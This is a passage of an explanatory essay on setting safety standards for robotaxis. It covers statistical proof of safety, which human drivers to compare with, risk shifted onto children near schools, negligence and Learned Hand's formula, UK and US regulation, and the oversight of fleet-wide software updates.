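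A regulator would also find it hard to recognise a car that was 10% safer. A fleet would have to drive about 18 billion miles, or some 90 years at Waymo's present pace, to have an even chance of showing a 10% reduction in deaths with 95% confidence. The same test for injuries would take about 320 million miles. A rule that allowed release at 10% safer would in practice admit some fleets that were worse than human drivers. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted method for telling when a car had reached a given level of safety.

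Cheap rides could also cancel out a small safety improvement by encouraging people to travel more. If automated cars were 10% safer per mile but people travelled 20% farther, deaths would rise by 8%. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman therefore prefers to count deaths per person instead of per mile, and would also count people who leave safer buses and trains for robotaxis. One reader objected that extra trips have value too. This is a fair objection, because a city could also reduce deaths per person by discouraging travel.

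A company can avoid much of this dilemma by releasing a small fleet first and expanding it as the evidence improves. Suppose a fleet is twice as dangerous as human drivers, but nobody knows it yet. Over 100 million miles, it would injure about 76 more people than human drivers would, and by then there would almost certainly be enough data to reveal the danger. If the fleet instead did a tenth of American driving in its first year, it would injure about 240,000 more. Expanding slowly delays the benefits of a good fleet, but a delay of a few years leads to far fewer deaths than the twenty-year delay in RAND's example. The method works only if the company reports honestly, a regulator can stop the expansion, and software updates don't make the earlier evidence out of date.

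### Which human driver to compare with

Definitions of positive risk balance compare self-driving cars with different kinds of human driving. An industry white paper quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) requires fewer crashes than the average human driver has. Op den Camp and de Gelder compare the car with a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) explains that under UN Regulation 157 and the European Union's approval rules, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than in a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

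Whether a fleet's injury rate is acceptable can depend on which human drivers it is compared with. Suppose drunk, tired and distracted people drive 10% of the miles and cause 40% of the injuries. The remaining drivers then injure 507 people per billion miles, compared with 760 for all drivers. For modern cars, a rough guide is Swiss Re's comparison of insurance claims, which implies that drivers of the newest cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general.

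| Comparison | Injuries per billion miles | 10% fleet (684 injuries) | 80% fleet (152 injuries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 760 | 10% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Average driver in a modern car | 608 | 13% more | 75% fewer |
| Sober, attentive driver | 507 | 35% more | 70% fewer |
| Sober, attentive driver in a modern car | 405 | 69% more | 63% fewer |

The 80% fleet passes every comparison, so the argument about drivers matters little for a fleet that good. Whether the 10% fleet passes depends entirely on how that argument is settled.

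Koopman considers it unfair to compare a new robotaxi on good roads with a population that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. He is right if the question is how well the software drives, but a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis needs to know what would happen without them, including crashes involving drunk drivers and old cars. The city should compare robotaxis with the average driver if they replace average driving, or with taxi drivers, who are usually sober, if they mostly replace taxis. A careful person choosing between a robotaxi and her own new car should use the bottom row. A government that could spend the same money on fitting crash avoidance to ordinary cars should use the second row.

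Another problem with the European standard is that nobody has turned it into a number. Nolte and colleagues note that the regulations specify what makes a risk unreasonable but don't define risk. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe an attempt to measure competence by having expert assessors judge people's driving, but its proof of concept covers only the distance drivers keep from the car ahead on a highway.

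An acceptable injury rate based on human driving will go out of date, whichever driver a regulator chooses as the benchmark. If crash-avoidance systems reduced injuries from human driving by 2% a year, a self-driving fleet that was 10% safer than today's average driver would lose its advantage in just over five years unless it improved too.

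## Objections to judging safety by total injuries

Suppose traffic in a city seriously injures 100 people a year, five of them children near schools. Robotaxis then replace all the human drivers. Serious injuries fall to 40 a year, but ten of the injured are children near schools.

| Serious injuries a year | Human drivers | Robotaxis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children near schools | 5 | 10 | 5 more |
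| All others | 95 | 30 | 65 fewer |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 fewer |

The fleet easily achieves a positive risk balance, but many people would hesitate to approve it.

### Moving harm from one group to another

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call this risk transfer. They argue that self-driving cars should cause as little of it as possible, even if that means preventing fewer injuries overall. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who wrote that a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians might be unacceptable, even though it saved a net 900 lives.

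Their main reason is that they expect the public to reject such a car. But a city also needs to know whether the public would be right to reject it. The better argument is that the extra danger is unfair to the children, who never agreed to it and bear it so that other people can be safer.

The obvious reply is that if the city refuses the robotaxis, 60 more people will be seriously hurt every year, since five children will be spared but 65 other people will be hurt. To justify refusing by weighing injuries, the city would have to count an injury to a child near a school as more than 13 times as bad as any other. Some of the 65 would also be children, hurt while riding in cars or on streets far from any school.

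The fairness argument also depends on how the city defines the groups. The table sorts injuries by place, but children who walk to school also cross other roads and ride in cars. Suppose schoolchildren suffer ten of the 95 other injuries, and robotaxis reduce these by 68%, as they do for everyone. The children's total then falls from 15 to about 13, so they are safer overall, although the street outside the school is more dangerous. If they suffer only five of the other injuries, their total rises from 10 to about 12, so they are less safe overall.

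A rule that no group may be worse off can also rule out a good fleet by chance. Suppose a fleet halves everyone's risk, and a regulator checks 100 small groups, in each of which human drivers would cause an average of one injury a year. About nine of the groups will have two or more injuries in the fleet's first year just by chance. The regulator therefore has to choose the groups in advance and allow for chance. The ten injuries near schools would still stand out, because a fleet as safe there as human drivers would have ten or more only about 3% of the time.

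Today's distribution of risk isn't necessarily fair either. The Conversation cites research in Portland which found that black pedestrians waited a third longer than white pedestrians to cross. Koopman and Widen mention a 2020 European Commission report that recommends designing self-driving cars to reduce existing inequalities in risk and to avoid increasing any group's risk.

Often, though, the city has a better option than either 100 injuries or 40. It could keep robotaxis off the streets around schools and leave those streets to human drivers. About five children and 30 other people would then be injured. A cruder restriction, such as the eight-hour ban on school days that Austin's school district wanted, would prevent fewer injuries. If the 65 prevented injuries were spread evenly over the year, about 11 of them would still happen under such a ban, for a total of about 46. That is six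 more than with no restriction, although no more children would be hurt near schools than before. The conflict between fairness and the total is hardest to avoid when the city can't remove the danger without losing the benefit too.

Koopman would replace the single total with several limits, all of which a fleet must meet. It must do no more harm overall than human drivers, must not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group, and must not behave in ways that would lose a person their driving licence. A fleet can't make up for breaking one limit by doing very well on another. He accepts that this may save somewhat fewer lives at first. However, human drivers break several of these limits themselves, so a city that rejects a fleet for breaking one may be left with human drivers who are worse.

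Harm can also shift from one person to another within a single crash. Koopman and Widen suggest that when a car can't avoid hurting someone, it should try to reduce the harm but never endanger anyone who wasn't already in danger. A car about to hit a tree would not be allowed to swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They admit that this rule may not minimise harm, but argue that nobody has agreed on a better one. Such crashes should be rare, so the rule would have little effect on total injuries.

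### Whether a good average excuses a known fault

Now suppose that the five extra injuries near schools come from a fault that the company's engineers have found and can repair. Leaving it in place might be negligent, which in law means failing to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. The owner owes a precaution if

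B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only makes the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability. The rule for when a car should brake uses the same reasoning. Hand's formula is less strict than the British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable, which can require a precaution that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents.

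Suppose the repair costs $1 million and the city values preventing a serious injury at $1 million. A year's delay then causes $5 million of expected harm, five times the cost of the repair, so the company is obliged to fix the fault. The 65 injuries that the robotaxis prevent elsewhere don't affect this calculation, because the robotaxis would still prevent them after the repair.

The injuries that robotaxis prevent would matter if the precaution were to take the whole fleet off the road. Suppose the repair takes two months. Grounding the fleet for that time would spare about one child, but human drivers would seriously injure about 11 other people whom the robotaxis would not have injured. The fleet's lower average injury rate is therefore a sound reason to keep the robotaxis running during the repair, but it doesn't justify postponing the repair, or driving past schools in the meantime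 if the cars could easily take another street.

Koopman and Widen also think that a good average does not excuse negligence. They write that a person who saves 1,000 lives doesn't get "a coupon for one free homicide". Courts decide guilt on the facts of each case, though a good record may reduce the penalty. Koopman and Widen would hold software to the same standard as a human driver and make the manufacturer responsible.

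One could object that this would force useful fleets to shut down. Suppose a fleet injures 40 people a year where human drivers would injure 100. The company would pay damages for the people it injured but receive nothing from the 60 it spared. If the damages bankrupted it, 60 more people a year would be hurt. But human drivers and their insurers pay for negligent crashes too. A fleet that injures fewer people should face fewer claims, so the company already benefits financially from its better average. The objection is stronger if juries award much more against a company than against a driver for the same injury.

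The formula is harder to apply to real faults because P, the probability of injury, is rarely known. The lack of reported injuries at school buses doesn't make P zero. To judge whether Waymo was negligent when it refused the Austin school district's request, a court would need to know how often Waymo's cars failed at stopped buses and how much the rides lost by agreeing would have been worth. Waymo has published neither figure.

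A drop in total injuries can also hide the fact that the software itself makes driving more dangerous. Suppose old cars injure 100 people, fitting them with automatic emergency braking would reduce this to 80, and then adding self-driving software would raise it to 90. The self-driving fleet injures 10 fewer people than the old cars, but 10 more than the same cars would with human drivers. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. As evidence that it can happen, they cite Goodall's estimate that early users of one driver-assistance feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off. The fleet would still be an improvement if nobody would otherwise have paid for the emergency braking, but if the city could get the braking without the software, that would be better.

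A fleet also needs to do more than avoid blame. Koopman and Widen give an example based on a 2022 crash, in which a robotaxi turns left across the path of a speeding car because it predicts that the car will turn too. The car goes straight, the robotaxi stops in front of it, and they collide. The company blames the speeding driver, but the robotaxi could have waited a few seconds. Koopman and Widen therefore want a fleet to have a better record than human drivers, both for the crashes it causes and for all the crashes it is in.

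Blame can also fall on the wrong person. After the death in Tempe, the operator received supervised probation, while Uber faced no criminal charges. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone who absorbs the blame for a badly designed system in this way a "moral crumple zone". Robotaxis have no operator aboard, but a remote assistant who answers a badly worded question could be blamed in the same way.

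Victims don't always have to prove negligence. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) explains that under a 2018 British law, the insurer must compensate people hurt by an insured vehicle that was driving itself. The law may not cover the robotaxis that Uber and Wayve launched in London in September 2026, because a safety driver must still supervise them. Compensation helps people after a crash, but it doesn't determine whether the company should have repaired the fault beforehand.

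### The careful and competent driver in law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses both a standard of conduct and a standard for overall road safety. Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. These must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without them.

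The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) contains a draft of these principles. The draft sets the standard at a careful and competent driver, and no higher. The government argues that such a driver is already safer than the average one, and that nobody has defined a higher standard. Under the draft, any comparison with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired, pay attention and follow the rules. This would rule out a comparison with all drivers, which is the easiest one for a company.

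The ten draft principles describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to conditions. An examiner who applied them to the Santa Monica collision would ask both how quickly the robotaxi braked and whether 17 miles an hour was too fast beside a queue of school traffic.

The British government rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It expects Britain to have too few self-driving cars to produce statistically significant results soon, and says local crash records are unreliable. Crash figures are also available only after a car is on the road, whereas examiners can test its behaviour beforehand. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an unusually concrete definition of a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

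This argument assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers in tests will, as a fleet, be as safe as careful drivers, and that assumption is weak. A driving test samples only a few situations, but when a person passes, we can reasonably expect them to understand a row of cones or a police roadblock that wasn't in the test. Waymo's record in closed freeway lanes shows that this inference is much less reliable for software.

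The draft addresses risk transfer by asking cars to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Robotaxis that doubled the number of children hurt near schools would probably violate this principle. But the minister only has to pay "particular regard" to the principles, so violating one wouldn't automatically keep a fleet off the road. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne argue for stronger wording. They want cars to take active steps to minimise risk, rather than only "seek" to minimise it, as the draft says. They also think that asking cars to "be considerate around" vulnerable people is too weak.

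techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* gives the view of a technology trade association. It supports the standard and the lack of numerical targets, but wants regulators to apply the principles flexibly. It also reports that, as of October 2026, the government still had to analyse the responses, and Parliament had to approve the final version. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* planned to have the necessary secondary legislation by the second half of 2027.

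According to Nolte and colleagues, the United Nations and European Union rules in the previous section apply the same standard to the "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users. That wording may not rule out a fleet that protects its passengers at the expense of pedestrians, if overall risk still falls. A broader UN regulation on automated driving would require the same level of safety, a structured safety case and a company system for managing safety. In June 2026, the UK government said this regulation had not yet been adopted, and expected it to come into force in early 2027 if adopted.

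The United States has no national approval process for self-driving cars before release. Companies certify that their cars meet federal vehicle standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. As Koopman and Widen explain, recalls usually concern a specific fault, so the agency can act on failures at school buses even if the fleet's injury rate is excellent. But recalls can miss a high crash rate that has no specific fault behind it. Koopman imagines a city where every robotaxi drives like an average 18-year-old. The robotaxis would crash more often than today's drivers, yet there might be no single defect to justify a recall.

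A California law enacted in September 2026 provides for penalties when self-driving cars block emergency operations, even if no one is hurt, though most of the law takes effect only in July 2028. California's order banning Waymo's driverless cars from freeways didn't depend on anyone getting hurt either. The new law goes further than a federal strategy published the same month. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the strategy creates no binding duties, though it promises an early notice about possible performance standards for automated driving.

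### Risk that is limited, justified and open to revision

Some failures will remain even if a company is careful and the law is clear. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) ask when people should accept such failures. They write mainly about robots that keep learning once they are in use, and they use "misalignment" to mean behaviour that conflicts with human values. They consider some misalignment inevitable because people disagree about values, values change, and nobody can build all of them into a machine.

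But they deny that a failure is acceptable just because it is inevitable. A designer may take every available precaution and still leave too much risk. They propose three conditions for accepting the remaining risk.

The risk must be limited, which depends on its likelihood and severity, but also on how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible, and whether many small risks add up to a large one. The risk must also be justified, which depends on who bears it, who had the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation. Majority acceptance isn't enough, because the people affected may lack information or alternatives. Finally, the assessment must remain open to revision. A playground designer can reduce the harm from falls with soft ground and low climbing frames, but children have since burned themselves on playground equipment as temperatures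 have risen, so equipment that once seemed safe has to be reassessed.

In the imaginary city, the risk near schools fails the second condition because the children who bear it had no say, and their parents can't opt out of the traffic outside the school. If the company avoids those streets while it repairs the fault, and the city can suspend the service if the repair fails, the remaining risk might meet all three conditions. The risk would not meet them if the fault were still there three years later. The yearly total would be about 40 injuries in both cases if the children's injuries fell only a little.

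The three conditions contain no numbers, so two regulators could agree on all of them and still disagree about a particular fleet of cars. Van Lier and colleagues also sometimes describe acceptable failures as those of minimal consequence. This fits a fall onto soft ground but not car crashes, because even a very good fleet will sometimes kill someone. For cars, the limit has to apply mainly to how often people are hurt and how many people one fault can hurt.

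Human driving wouldn't meet the conditions either. Pedestrians never agreed to the danger from drunk drivers, and no authority can correct every driver's habits at once. If a city applied the conditions only to robotaxis, it might reject the robotaxis and keep human drivers, who are more dangerous. It should therefore assess how far robotaxis and human drivers each meet every condition.

### Faults that a whole fleet shares

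The condition about revision matters most when thousands of cars run the same software. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, so the number of injuries in a large city varies little from year to year. But when "algorithms become policy," as The Conversation puts it, one engineer's decision can change how an entire fleet drives.

Suppose a steady fleet seriously injures about 40 people every year. An erratic fleet injures 30 in most years, but each year it has a 10% chance of getting a bad software update and injuring 130. Both average 40 a year. But the erratic fleet has a 59% chance of going five years without a bad update. If it does, it will look 25% safer than the steady fleet, and its injury total won't show how much harm the next update could do.

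The harm from a bad update can be estimated as

injuries = injuries per car per day × cars running the update × days until the repair

If the update injures one person per 10,000 car-days on average, running it on 3,000 cars for 90 days would injure about 27 people. If the company first installs it on 100 cars for 30 days, the expected number of injuries is 0.3, and there is a 74% chance that no one will be hurt. The company therefore can't rely on injuries in the trial to reveal the fault. But if there are 100 near misses for every injury, it should see about 30 near misses. A regulator could limit how many cars receive an untested update and require the company to report near misses, without waiting for enough injuries to estimate a rate.

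Waymo took 89 days to repair the school bus fault and six months to repair the one that made cars lose a police officer's commands when the officer was hidden from view. That is still much faster than anyone could change the habits of 3,000 human drivers. But Waymo's cars went on passing stopped buses after the school bus repair. Because repairs can fail, someone outside the company must also be able to change what the cars are allowed to do.

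Van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in stages, like a social experiment that people can alter or stop. The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S'pore roads* (2026) describes something similar in Singapore. A vehicle run by the company Grab turned left while two pedestrians were at the crossing. When one of them stepped out, the vehicle and its safety operator braked and steered away, and nobody was hurt. Grab then paused testing at all similar junctions. When another company's vehicle stopped illegally inside a marked box at a junction, the company changed its software, and the regulator is monitoring whether the change works.

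Pausing a fleet of only 30 vehicles does little harm. In the imaginary city, where robotaxis do all the driving, a complete halt would return everyone to human drivers, and more than one extra person a week would be seriously injured. If the regulator can only approve or ban the whole fleet, it will have more reason to hesitate before banning it as the fleet grows. It therefore needs the power to stop cars from making one manoeuvre, using one type of street or running one version of the software, without halting the whole fleet.
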